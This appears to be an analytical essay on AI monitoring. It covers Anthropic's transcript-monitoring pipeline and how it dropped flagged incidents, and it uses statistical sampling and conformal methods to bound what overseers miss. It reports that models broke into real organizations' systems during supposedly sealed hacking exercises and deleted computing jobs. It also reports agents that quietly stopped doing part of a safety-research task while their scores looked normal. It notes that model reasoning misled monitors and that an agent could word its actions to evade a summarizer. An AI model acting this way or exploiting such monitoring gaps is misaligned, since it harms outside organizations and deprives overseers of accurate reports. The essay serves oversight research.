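Anthropic also uses hierarchical summarization to monitor the agents its staff use, and its April 2026 alignment risk update describes the whole pipeline. One monitor reads what the model writes, including its reasoning, and covers all such traffic from the most common agent software. A second monitor also reads the prompts, but covers only part of the traffic: 25 percent of the steps in which common agents take actions, 0.2 percent of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use, and everything the first monitor flagged. A further stage discards 95 percent of the second monitor's flags as likely false alarms and uses summaries to pass about 30 transcripts a week to a researcher. Across both monitors, people review around 50 transcripts a week.

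A monitor that samples 0.2 percent of steps is still likely to read part of a long run. If each step has an independent 1 in 500 chance of being sampled, then in a run of 2,400 tool calls, the monitor has a 99 percent chance of reading at least one call and will read about five on average. Each sampled step comes with the conversation before it, so the monitor may also see earlier misconduct.

The second monitor then has to notice that misconduct among a great deal of harmless text. On a benchmark of 20 difficult transcripts, its current version flagged 87 percent. When Anthropic put 200,000 tokens of harmless text before each transcript, the monitor flagged 63 percent, and with another 200,000 tokens after it, 32 percent. The monitor did better on an internal test set, flagging 87 percent with either 200,000 or 400,000 harmless tokens before the transcript. Anthropic considers putting text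 on both sides less realistic because it runs the monitor many times within a transcript. That argument is fair where Anthropic samples a quarter of the steps, but weaker where it samples 0.2 percent.

The later stage, which involves the summaries, has been tested less. Anthropic planted five transcripts from an internal exercise in a day's traffic, and four of them reached the researchers. With five cases, the true share could be from about 28 to 99 percent. Anthropic also changes the filters regularly without checking the effect on recall, so the result may describe a filter that is no longer in use. It didn't run this test for flags from the first monitor.

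In real use, the pipeline surfaced several of the most dangerous actions that Claude Mythos Preview took inside Anthropic, along with several cases of dishonesty that nobody had found by other means. But the model twice accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, and although the monitor flagged both incidents, neither reached a researcher. Anthropic thinks the later stage dropped them because it focuses on a list of high-risk scenarios.

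Both times, the pipeline detected the event but dropped it when selecting what to report. Anthropic updated the pipeline and described it again in its August 2026 Risk Report, which covers events up to mid-July. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the later stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but also discarded most of the true positives in two tests.

That may be less alarming than it sounds. Anthropic argues that a model inclined to cause harm would probably try more than once, and catching one attempt would be enough to start an investigation. If each attempt has a 40 percent chance of reaching a researcher, ten attempts have a 99 percent chance of exposing the model, but only if the chances are independent. thezvi similarly argues that losing true positives at random would probably be fine, but losing them in a predictable pattern would be a real problem.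 The two deletions look like a pattern, because the filter dropped two events of the same kind, apparently for the same reason, and might well have dropped ten more.

People can also discard a correct warning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practice, and that human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms. The flawed environments then stayed in use longer than they should have. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing new environments faster than its systems could vet them, and every flag needed a human decision. When it froze changes for about a month to catch up, it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use. Better summaries might have helped those reviewers, but fewer cases per person would have helped too.

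### Summaries shown in place of reasoning

Anthropic's monitors read Claude's reasoning in full, but since Claude Opus 4, customers have by default received a summary of it, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Since Claude Fable 5, a smaller model has also rewritten remarks of 50 to 500 tokens that a model makes between tool calls as shorter paraphrases.

The measures are meant to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on another model's transcripts. Anthropic tested them by training models on transcripts from its products, and found that the measures clearly reduced the gains on coding and hacking tests, with mixed results in biology. In effect, it measured how much useful information the summaries remove.

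A company that uses Claude for its own database job has to oversee the agent with this reduced text, though nobody decided what to remove with that company's decisions in mind. The details that teach another model how to get past a locked table may be the same ones a reviewer needs to see what the agent did. Tool calls still appear in the customer's own logs, so the missing information is mainly the agent's reasons for its actions. Anthropic could measure this loss too, by giving monitors the full and shortened versions of runs with known offences and comparing how often they miss the offences in each.

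The full reasoning is also imperfect evidence. During training, the programs that graded the models sometimes had access to reasoning that should have been hidden from them, which can teach a model to write reasoning that scores well. According to figures quoted by thezvi, this affected 5.1 percent of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 0.2 to 2.7 percent for four other releases. Anthropic has repeatedly found new leaks after believing it had removed almost all of them.

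### The search through Anthropic's transcripts

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own hacking exercises, which required searching a very large number of old records for something its monitoring had not reported.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers the first round. The company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and within a day it had found three incidents. In each, Claude had broken into a real organization's systems during an exercise that was supposed to be sealed off. The incidents involved six runs, four of them against the same target, and the earliest dated from April. Two of the three organizations had noticed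 nothing when Anthropic contacted them, and the company had not yet reached the third.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Before this review, Anthropic had generally checked evaluations by running automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterward. A random 1 percent sample would have had only a 6 percent chance of including any of the six. A 95 percent chance would have required sampling about 39 percent of the runs, or 55,000 transcripts. Having a model read every transcript was clearly better, and it worked quickly once somebody had a reason to look. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, complained in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The complaint seems fair, given what prompted the review.

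The first search also missed a set of transcripts of runs that also had internet access. To save time, Anthropic had relied on an agentic search, in which a model decides where to look. Anthropic discovered the missed transcripts in August, while it was assembling files for METR. They contained a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

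This loss occurred before any summarizing. Even if the model had read all 141,006 runs perfectly, it would have missed the fourth incident, because that transcript was not among them. Reporting the number of runs reviewed also made the first search look more complete than it was, because readers had no way to tell how many the company should have reviewed.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including non-hacking evaluations, training runs and the logs of sub-agents. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 percent, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

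The wider search fixes the main weakness of the first, because nobody had to decide in advance which environments might have been connected. Its result is good evidence that Anthropic's models hadn't carried out many similar break-ins, but weaker evidence that there were exactly four. Finding the known incidents again tests the search on only four cases, and its designers already knew what those cases looked like. The first scan would also have missed any misconduct that left no sign of internet access. In the database job, for example, the use of a colleague's password happened entirely on the company's own network.

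The second step depended on how well Claude reads transcripts. When Anthropic tested monitors on Claude Mythos 5's run, the model's reasoning misled some of them. A search that uses a similar reader could make the same mistake, although this one did find the incidents that people already knew about.

### Two accounts of the same transcripts

Anthropic's descriptions of the incidents are also summaries of long records, and people wrote them to inform decisions. The first appeared on July 30, a week after the search began, and the second followed a longer investigation. The two descriptions differ in several ways that would matter to a reader deciding how much to worry.

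| Account of July 30 | Later assessment |
|---|---|
| There were three incidents, the earliest in April. | There were four, the earliest in January. |
| The models attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the exercise. | Their reasoning was biased toward that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it. |
| The newest model stopped when it realized its target was real. | When researchers reran it from earlier points, it usually went on attacking. |
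| The incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. | They reflect two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning and recklessness. |

On the third difference, the July account was accurate about what happened, since the model did stop. Anthropic cautiously took this as consistent with newer models behaving better, and listed it among its reasons for optimism. But nobody could have learned from the transcript alone that the model might easily have carried on. Finding that out took new runs of the model, just as only a test restore would show whether the backup in the database job is usable.

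The second difference comes from the evidence the first account relied on. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation, and the early summary gave this as an explanation of their behavior. Anthropic attributes the mistake to wanting to disclose the incidents quickly, which was probably the right priority because affected organizations needed to know. A quick summary like this is acceptable for warning people but less acceptable for deciding whether a model is safe to use, and this one was used for both.

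### The shared notebook

*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, describes in detail another case from the August Risk Report, in which researchers followed the work as it happened and still missed what mattered. Several Claude agents were looking for training data that seems harmless to a monitor but makes a model trained on it misbehave. The agents shared one notebook and submitted their datasets to an automatic scoring program. The researchers rarely dealt with the agents directly and followed progress mainly through the scores, the datasets and summaries.

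One agent wrote in its reasoning that the task amounted to optimizing data to get past safety monitoring. It accepted that the research was legitimate but decided to stop looking for new techniques and only improve the existing ones. It recorded this decision in the notebook, and later agents followed it. The scores still looked normal. After three days, somebody noticed that progress was slower than expected and found the reason in the notebook.

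This could have happened even if every indicator was accurate. The program presumably scored how well each dataset worked, and improving an old technique can produce datasets that work well. A count of new techniques would have exposed the change on the first day, as would routinely asking the summarizer whether any agent had declined or narrowed part of its task. The researchers needed to see one sentence, which the agents had written in a file that anyone on the project could read.

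The notebook successfully passed the decision from agent to agent, much as a correctly stated rule usually survived from one note to the next in Liu's chains of game players. The agents told one another what they needed to continue the work, which differed from what the researchers needed to oversee it. A summary of the notebook written for the next agent might have kept the decision, but a progress report for the researchers could easily treat it as a detail of method.

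People disagree about how bad the agents' conduct was. Anthropic is troubled that the agents withheld effort on safety research without anyone noticing, and that the behavior spread. thezvi has some sympathy with the agents, since their task was to invent new ways of making models misbehave, and calls the case a process failure, perhaps combined with a failure of trust. On that view, an agent unwilling to do a task should be free to refuse openly. Both views imply that the researchers should have known the agents were withholding effort.

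Three days of slower work is a minor setback. Anthropic itself raises the more serious concern that agents might not write down their reasons next time. The decision would then be missing from the record, and no summarizer could report it. The only sign would be slow progress, which somebody would notice only if they had a realistic idea of how fast the work should go. Judging that speed gets harder as agents take on work that people have never done.

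### Why these cases don't give a miss rate

In several of the failures that Anthropic has described, something other than its monitoring led people to the problem:

| Failure | What led people to it |
|---|---|
| Agents stopped looking for new techniques | Someone noticed slow progress and read the notebook |
| Models broke into real systems during exercises | OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and later staff gathered files for METR |
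| An unmonitored agent deleted a large number of computing jobs | The deletion itself |
| A faulty filter let unwanted transcripts into the training data of several generations of models | Staff investigated worrying behavior in a recent model |

The pipeline flagged two of the deletions and then dropped them, but in the third case it had nothing to flag. An employee whose AI use was not logged had given an agent an open-ended task, and the sub-agents it started were also unmonitored. Anthropic believes that the sub-agent responsible meant to delete only its own jobs, but as rud.is points out, the company can't confirm this without a monitoring record.

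The table doesn't show how often monitoring works. The August report lists these cases as failures of safety processes, so an incident that a monitor caught on time wouldn't be among them. The April update describes several such catches. A fair comparison would need both kinds of case, as well as the incidents that neither monitors nor people have found.

Incidents that a search misses do not appear in any published account. If Anthropic's search finds 90 percent of serious break-ins, four known incidents would suggest a total of four or five. If it finds only half, there were probably about eight. The company's report would read the same in both cases. A short list of incidents therefore could come from a developer with excellent monitoring and few incidents, or from one that had many and missed most of them.

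When Anthropic assessed its risks in February 2026, it didn't know that its biological-weapons classifiers had been off for millions of contractors' conversations. It has since used Claude Sonnet 5 to scan the conversations it had kept. Apart from red-teaming, the scan flagged 62 conversations, and the company found no concerning misuse in them. It still downgraded its February verdict, The Next Web reported. According to a news story carried by Webull, Anthropic also acknowledged concern about similar gaps elsewhere, which is reasonable given that nobody noticed this one for eleven months.

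Most of this evidence also comes from one company, Anthropic, which chose what to disclose and withheld some passages, including details of the weaknesses in its monitoring. OpenAI's snapshot of how few actions reach a person doesn't make up for these limits. The number of failures a company discloses depends on how many there were, how hard it looked and how much it was willing to publish, so Anthropic's long list isn't evidence that its oversight is worse than anyone else's.

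Outside investigators can reduce reliance on what a company chooses to disclose. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) assessed risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. For the break-ins, Anthropic has agreed to give METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information. But METR can't read hundreds of millions of transcripts either, so estimating a miss rate would still require planted cases or random checks.

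## Bounding what reviewers never see

Counting what a search missed requires reading everything it set aside, but an overseer can put an upper limit on the amount by reading a random sample of the unread material. Another approach is to tune the summarizer on records that people have already marked up, so that it loses important content at no more than a chosen rate. Both approaches have mathematical guarantees, which are weakest for rare events.

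### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose that a share p of the unread items is relevant, and someone reads n of them, chosen at random. The chance that none of the n is relevant is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest share that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, we set this chance to 5 percent and solve for p:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p) \approx -3 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

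The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If the true share were above 3/n, fewer than one sample in 20 would be clean. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. If none of 1,500 patients had a seizure, the true rate could still be as high as one in 500. The rule also works for subgroups, so if 30 of those patients were over 80, the upper limit for that age group is about one in ten.

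The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's search for break-ins by its models, in which a first scan left about 472 million transcripts unflagged. If someone read 3,000 of these at random and found nothing relevant, up to 0.1 percent of the unflagged transcripts, or about 470,000, could still be relevant.

Ruling out a small number takes far more reading. If ten relevant transcripts remain and someone reads a random fraction f of the pile, the chance of missing all ten is (1 − f)¹⁰. This falls to 5 percent when

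$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26$$

Ruling out ten or more cases of misconduct would therefore mean reading about 26 percent of the transcripts, or roughly 122 million. Ruling out even one would mean reading 95 percent, so a random sample can realistically show only that misconduct isn't widespread.

In return, the rule assumes only that the person reading the sample would recognize a relevant item. The overseer picks the sample at random, so the limit holds however the agents behaved, even if one of them was trying to hide something.

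### The elusion test

Lawyers have used samples like this for years, because a party to a lawsuit may have to find the relevant documents among millions. In an elusion test, as the law firm Sidley describes it, that party reviews a random sample of the "null set", which consists of the documents that no search term matched and those that reviewers judged irrelevant. In one patent dispute, an order required the company Deal Genius to run such a test on documents that its searches hadn't matched. According to the decision on FindLaw, this was to make sure that relevant documents weren't missed.

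The test is popular partly because it is easy. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, an article from ACEDS, an association of legal document specialists, says that recall is hard to estimate from a random sample when relevant documents are very rare. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) give figures that show why in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*. If a random sample of the whole collection contains 14 relevant documents, and the search caught all 14, recall is at least 80 percent with 95 percent confidence. In one of their test categories, about one document in 410 was relevant, so a reviewer would have to read about 5,700 documents to find 14. The known break-ins make up seven of Anthropic's 481 million transcripts, or about one in 69 million, so this method is infeasible there.

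An elusion test avoids the problem by measuring elusion instead, which is the share of documents the search left out that are relevant. The lawyers Lee and Podolny note that the same low rate can be a good sign in one collection and a warning in another where few documents are relevant. If a sample of 3,000 excluded transcripts contained no relevant ones, Anthropic could report an elusion of at most 0.1 percent even if its search had found seven relevant transcripts and missed 470,000, a recall of 0.0015 percent.

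The usual sample sizes can also give a false sense of precision. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes "an odd fixation on the number 2399" among lawyers, who use it because a sample of that size estimates elusion to within 2 percentage points. Two percent of 472 million transcripts is more than 9 million. Even if a sample of 2,399 contains no relevant transcripts, about 590,000 of the 472 million could still be relevant. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) objects to describing samples by their margin of error at all, because this implies that they estimate recall with the same precision.

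Repeating the test also weakens it. Lewis and colleagues describe teams that sample the unread pile, resume the review if they find anything relevant, and repeat until a sample contains nothing relevant. If an inadequate search has a 5 percent chance of passing each time, and the extra work doesn't improve it, it has a 23 percent chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Setting the sample and the pass mark in advance avoids this problem. For 80 percent recall with 95 percent confidence, Lewis and colleagues calculate pass marks that include 14 out of 14 known relevant documents, 28 out of 30 and 45 out of 50. The larger samples take more work, but a search can still pass if one document is mislabeled.

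### When the person reading the sample misses something

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a trial found no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. The same question can go into the formula. If the person reading the sample recognizes only a share s of the relevant items, the chance of a clean report is (1 − sp)ⁿ, and the limit becomes

$$p \approx \frac{3}{s\,n}$$

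In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked clinicians to find important content that AI summaries of medical records had left out. Without help, they found 50.4 percent of it on average. If a reader had that success rate, the limit for the unflagged transcripts would rise from 470,000 to about 930,000.

A fair test also requires reading the record itself rather than its summary. Reading the log of the hypothetical database job would take 150 hours at 250 words a minute, so a company may prefer to sample shorter passages. The limit then applies to the share of passages rather than the share of runs.

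Having a model read the sample is much cheaper, but a model that missed an event during the search will probably miss it again, so s could be close to zero for the events that remain. Showing the second reader different evidence may help. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the transcript in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package, the monitor flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions. It flagged about 50 percent after the researchers removed the model's reasoning.

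Reviewers can also miss things in material they have read. ACEDS describes a collection in which reviewers judged 250,000 documents relevant and 750,000 irrelevant, and left 4 million unread. Sampling only the unread documents gives an estimate of 80,000 relevant ones among them, which puts recall at 76 percent. Sampling all three groups lowers the estimate to around 40 percent, because it reveals many relevant documents that reviewers had wrongly rejected and some irrelevant ones they had accepted. The example's totals don't quite add up, so the exact figure is uncertain. An overseer who wants to know how much misconduct goes unnoticed should also sample the runs that reviewers opened and cleared.

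### Sampling some groups more heavily

In stratified sampling, the overseer divides the material into groups, samples each group separately and weights the results by group size. If group h makes up a share W_h of the material and its sample contains a share p̂_h of relevant items, the overall estimate is

$$\hat p = \sum_h W_h\,\hat p_h$$

Anthropic used this method to study training episodes in which a model did something reckless or dishonest and excused it on the grounds that the environment was simulated. It sampled episodes from families of similar tasks, had them graded, and weighted the results by the number of episodes in each family. In certain tasks that involved websites or operating a computer, the estimated rate of such episodes for Mythos 5 was 0.65 percent early in training and 0.14 percent late.

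Stratified samples are especially good at exposing a bad search. Suppose that 1,000 relevant transcripts remain among the 472 million, and a classifier ranks 900 of them in the riskiest 1 percent. A random sample of 100,000 from the whole pile has only a 19 percent chance of including any of the 1,000. A sample of the same size from the riskiest 1 percent would include about 19 of them, enough for an overseer to know that the search needed work.

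A clean result from the riskiest group is less informative. If someone read 3,000 transcripts from that group and found nothing, at most about 4,700 relevant ones would remain in it, but they would have learned nothing about the other 99 percent of the pile. The overseer has to sample there too, and the limit for such a large group will still be in the hundreds of thousands. Each limit also has a 5 percent chance of being wrong. For both limits to hold at once with 95 percent confidence, the 3 in the rule has to become about 3.7.

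### Planted cases

An overseer who can't find enough real cases can make some. To test the database company's pipeline, for instance, someone could take logs from harmless jobs, insert lines in which the agent turns off a backup check, and count how many of these cases reach a reviewer. If all r of them do, the derivation is the same as before, with recall in place of 1 − p:

$$\text{recall}^{\,r} = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{recall} = 0.05^{1/r} \approx 1 - \frac{3}{r}$$

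If all 300 planted cases are found, recall is at least 99 percent. A single miss raises the upper limit on the miss rate from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent, and bringing it back to 1 percent would take a test of roughly 470 cases with only one miss. Anthropic's wider search found all four known incidents again, but a test that small would show only that recall is at least 47 percent, even if those incidents had been a random sample of all the break-ins.

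The main advantage of planted cases is that the limit they set on what a search misses doesn't depend on how rare real incidents are. If a search with a recall of at least 99 percent found four incidents, it probably missed none. If a random sample of 3,000 from the same pile contained no incidents, the pile could still contain up to 470,000.

The much tighter limit assumes that the planted cases are like the real ones, an assumption the random sample doesn't need. The monitor that flagged 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions flagged about half of what Claude Opus 4.7 did while attacking a real company. If someone had planted 300 cases modeled on Opus 4.7, the monitor might have caught every one, and the overseer would have had no warning about Mythos 5. If a tenth of real cases are of a kind nobody planted, and the search misses them all, recall is at most 90 percent, whatever the test result.

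Planted cases should therefore vary widely, and people who didn't build the summarizer should write at least some of them. The cases should also go through the whole pipeline, including the reviewers, so the result includes the reviewers' own misses and nobody has to estimate s separately.

### Summaries with a calibrated cutoff

Sampling and planted cases measure a process that already exists. Conformal prediction instead adjusts a model's output to meet a chosen error rate, using examples for which people know the right answer. Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*, applied it to summaries for the first time. Their method, Conformal Importance Summarization, produces an extract made of sentences copied from the document:

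1. People mark the important sentences in n documents.
2. A model gives every sentence in those documents a score for importance, usually between 0 and 1.
3. Each document gets the lowest score among its important sentences. This is the highest cutoff that would keep them all.
4. Software sorts the n document scores from lowest to highest. For an allowed error rate α, the cutoff is the score at position α(n + 1), rounded down.
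5. In a new document, the extract keeps every sentence that scores at or above the cutoff.

With 100 marked documents and an error rate of 5 percent, position 5.05 rounds down to 5, so the cutoff is the fifth-lowest score. Users can also settle for keeping a share β of the important sentences, in which case step 3 uses the highest cutoff that keeps that share. If B is the share that the extract of a new document keeps, the theorem says that

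$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(B \ge \beta) \;<\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

The proof requires the documents to be exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new document's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 101 scores. Its extract falls short only if its score is one of the five lowest, which has a probability of 5/101, or 4.95 percent.

The guarantee holds even if the model scores importance poorly. If it sometimes gives important sentences very low scores, the cutoff drops and the extracts get longer. An error rate of 5 percent requires at least 19 marked documents, and a rate of 0.1 percent requires at least 999.

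Kuwahara and colleagues tested the method on earnings calls, Chinese customer-service conversations, news articles, scientific papers, and conversations between doctors and patients. They used 100 documents for calibration and at least 900 for testing. The success rate, averaged over 400 random splits, stayed within the theorem's bounds apart from minor deviations. A company that calibrates only once may get a lower rate. With 100 documents and a 95 percent target, the standard deviation between splits was about 2 percentage points, so a true success rate of 91 percent would not be very surprising.

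The extracts were long. With a modest target of keeping 80 percent of the important sentences in 80 percent of documents, the method removed between 14 and 49 percent of sentences using scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the earnings calls, one sentence in ten was important, but the extracts kept 63 percent of all sentences. Even with 49 percent removed, an extract of the database job's 3-million-token log would be about 1.5 million tokens long, compared with 500 tokens for the report in that example.

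Better scores can shorten the extracts. *Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) averages the scores from four versions of a model, each given a different selection of worked examples. Averaging helps when the versions underrate different sentences, but not when they all underrate the same one. Suppose one version scores two important lines at 0.2 and 0.8, and another scores them at 0.9 and 0.3. Either version alone would need a cutoff of 0.3 or lower to keep both lines, but both averages are 0.55, so the cutoff can be higher. Across seven tasks, the method cut the retained text by up to about half with the same guarantee, using 150 to 440 labeled examples per task.

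### What the guarantee means for agent logs

The guarantee requires people to label important content, which is slow when the records are long. Reading 100 logs of 3 million tokens each would take about 15,000 hours. A company could instead label 50,000-token pieces, which take about two and a half hours each, but a 5 percent error rate would then apply to each piece, so a log of 60 pieces could lose something important in three of them on average.

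A model can do the labeling, as one did for the medical conversations that Kuwahara and colleagues used, but the guarantee then covers only what that model labels important. People also disagree about what is important. When Bedi and colleagues checked a related method on 15 records of medical visits, it failed to flag 6.7 percent of omissions according to one clinician's labels and 21.0 percent according to another's.

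Exchangeability is a stronger assumption for agents than for news articles. A new model version can behave differently from the one whose logs people labeled, and an agent that knows how the summarizer works could describe its actions in words that score low.

The guarantee also no longer holds once a model rewrites the extract. Kuwahara and colleagues tested this on earnings calls with a target success rate of 80 percent, telling the model to keep all the information. The rewritten summaries met the target less often than the extracts, but much more often than summaries from a model that worked directly from the full text, which succeeded on only 55 to 70 percent of documents. Extracting before rewriting therefore looks like good practice, but an overseer would have to measure the loss from rewriting separately.

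The most serious limitation for oversight is that the promise is an average over documents. If one document in 1,000 contains misconduct, a 95 percent promise is compatible with missing every instance. The 100 calibration documents probably wouldn't reveal the problem, since there is a 90 percent chance that none contains misconduct.

Taken literally, the method could even recommend an empty summary. Suppose that only misconduct counts as important. In a log without any, no cutoff is too high, because there is nothing to lose. At least 96 of the 100 logs will almost certainly be of this kind, so the fifth-lowest score sets no upper limit on the cutoff. The extract can then leave out everything and still keep its promise. (The formula for B divides by the number of important sentences, so it leaves this case undefined, and treating such logs as successes is the natural way to fill the gap.)

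The fix is to calibrate only on runs that contain misconduct and apply the resulting cutoff to every run. This guarantees that at least 95 percent of runs with misconduct keep the lines that reveal it, however rare such runs are. Calibration needs at least 19 of these runs, and if one run in 1,000 contains misconduct, finding 19 means reading about 19,000 logs. In practice, most would have to be planted, and the guarantee would again cover only the kinds of misconduct that were planted.

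### Guarantees for groups and under changing conditions

An average can also hide poor results for a category of cases. *Conformal Coverage Guarantees for Any Video Temporal Grounder* (2026) applies conformal prediction to models that find the part of a video matching a description. For one model, the output contained the right answer in 87.9 percent of cases overall, but in only 75.2 percent of those labeled "Long".

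One solution is to set a separate cutoff for each group. Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* that this gives the full guarantee within every group. Their method removes false claims from a model's answers, but the same argument works for keeping important sentences. For oversight, the groups could be kinds of task or versions of the agent. Each group needs its own labeled examples, so ten groups with a 5 percent error rate need at least 190 examples in total. Small groups get more cautious cutoffs, which in summaries would mean longer extracts.

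Someone has to define the groups in advance, and the software has to be able to assign each new log to one. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) reduces the work of choosing the groups. It trains a second model to estimate where a classifier is reliable, sorts cases by that estimate, and calibrates separately for each group. A similar model could identify logs that a summarizer is likely to handle badly. But if it wrongly rated logs with a new kind of misconduct as easy, it would group them with logs that are easy to summarize.

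When conditions change, the overseer can give more weight to labeled examples that resemble the new data. In the video study, this fully restored the guarantee when the researchers moved from one collection to another, but didn't help at all in the opposite direction, because the calibration data lacked the kind of examples the new collection required. Likewise, if none of the labeled logs comes from an agent with open internet access, reweighting can't make them informative about an agent that has it, and the overseer has to label logs from such an agent.

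### Flagging what a summary left out

Reviewers usually get rewritten summaries, so a guarantee for copied sentences doesn't help them much. CARE, the system that Bedi and colleagues built for medical summaries, leaves the summary unchanged and flags source sentences that the summary probably omitted. A model scores each source sentence for its importance and for how likely the summary is to have omitted it. Clinicians see the sentence if both scores exceed their cutoffs.

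To choose the two cutoffs, the system works through 441 pairs in an order fixed beforehand, starting with the pair that flags every sentence. For each pair, it tests whether the average share of omissions left unflagged could exceed the target, and it stops at the first pair that fails. It then uses the passing pair that flags the fewest sentences. With 95 percent confidence, the average share left unflagged is within the target. This guarantee requires at least 19 labeled documents for a target of 15 percent, because 0.85¹⁹ is just under 0.05. For a target of 1 percent it requires at least 299, about what the rule of three gives.

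With a 15 percent target, the system left between 2.0 and 10.4 percent of omissions unflagged across five collections. On the three collections of longer documents, however, it had to flag 62 to 72 percent of all source sentences, and it still missed at least one omission in 56 to 94 percent of the documents. The average also treats every omission alike, however serious. Documents without omissions count as having no loss, so this guarantee has the same weakness as the one for extracts when misconduct is rare.

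The flags seem to help people. In 75 reviews by three clinicians, the share of omissions that either the clinician or the system identified rose from 50.4 to 79.0 percent, and the reviews took no longer. The share that clinicians highlighted themselves rose to 60.3 percent, but that increase could be due to chance.

Bedi and colleagues also found that adding a filter after calibration can invalidate the guarantee. When they calibrated the importance cutoff and then applied a second, uncalibrated cutoff, the share of omissions left unflagged rose to between 19 and 50 percent. A company that adds a filter for false alarms after a calibrated monitor runs the same risk, so it should calibrate the two together.

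*Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (Feng, Sui and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal prediction directly to agents. Given the log of a failed run, the method returns an unbroken stretch of steps that contains the decisive error with a chosen probability. Starting from the last step, it adds earlier steps until a model's estimate that the error is among them passes a calibrated threshold. It then does the same from the first step forward and returns the overlap. A reviewer would find an unbroken stretch easier to follow than scattered steps. But the method assumes that there is one decisive error and that somebody already knows the run failed, so it could help explain why the database job went wrong but not help decide which of the weekend's 400 jobs to investigate.

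### What each method limits

| Method | What it limits | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Clean random sample of n unread items | The share of unread items that are relevant, to about 3/n | Whoever reads the sample recognizes relevant items |
| Clean stratified sample | The same share within each group | The same, with enough items read in every group |
| r planted cases, all found | The miss rate, to about 3/r | Real cases resemble the planted ones |
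| Conformal Importance Summarization | The share of documents whose extract loses too much important content | New documents resemble the labeled ones, and nobody rewrites the extract |
| CARE | The average share of omissions left unflagged | New documents resemble the labeled ones, and the labels are right |

Random samples can reveal when the assumptions behind the other methods have failed. If a search has passed a test with 300 planted cases, and a random sample of unread runs then turns up a kind of misconduct that nobody planted, the overseer learns that the 99 percent figure didn't cover it. The overseer can then use that find as a model for new planted cases and labeled examples. A clean sample gives little reassurance about rare misconduct, because misconduct that occurs in one run in 100,000 is very unlikely to appear in a sample of 3,000.

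## How courts, auditors and clinicians set tolerances for loss

A good test can establish that a process misses at most 1 percent of relevant events, but somebody still has to decide whether 1 percent is low enough. Courts, auditors and doctors also make decisions from condensed evidence, so they faced this problem long before AI developers did. They solved it in different ways, and only auditors rely mainly on a number.

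### Summaries as evidence in court

Some trials involve more records than a jury could read. Rule 1006 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, as amended in December 2024, lets a judge admit a summary as proof of what such records contain. The party offering the summary must let the other parties examine or copy the originals at a reasonable time and place, and the judge can order that party to bring the originals to court.

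*Rule 1006. Summaries to Prove Content* sets no limit on what a summary may leave out. It relies on an opponent who can read the originals and wants to find fault with the summary. This check matters because, as the committee note points out, the summary may be the only evidence about the records that the jury examines. The note adds that the judge must give all parties a fair opportunity to evaluate the summary, and that an inaccurate or argumentative one may be too prejudicial or confusing to admit.

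This arrangement deals with omissions better than checking citations, because the opponent can start from the record. It also helps with changes of emphasis. The report on the invented database job described the agent's use of a colleague's password as "a small permissions issue", and the colleague would surely have objected. But AI oversight usually has no opponent with both the access and the motive to look. METR's agreement with Anthropic to examine transcripts related to the break-ins comes closer to providing one than most arrangements.

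The records behind a Rule 1006 summary must also be admissible, so a party can't get inadmissible evidence into a trial by summarizing it. A similar rule would be useful for agent logs. If an agent writes that it compared the row counts, a summary that repeats the claim is no better evidence than the claim itself.

### Recall targets in document review

Before a trial, each side may have to search its own files for documents the other side has requested. Lawyers increasingly use models trained on documents the lawyers have labeled. In *Opinion & Order*, Judge Peck quotes a 2012 ruling that appears to have been the first to approve computer-assisted review. The ruling called the method acceptable in appropriate cases and endorsed no particular product. *TAR Case Law*, a guide from the software vendor Everlaw, says the ruling described the goal as higher recall and precision than another review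 method would achieve, at a cost proportionate to the value of the case.

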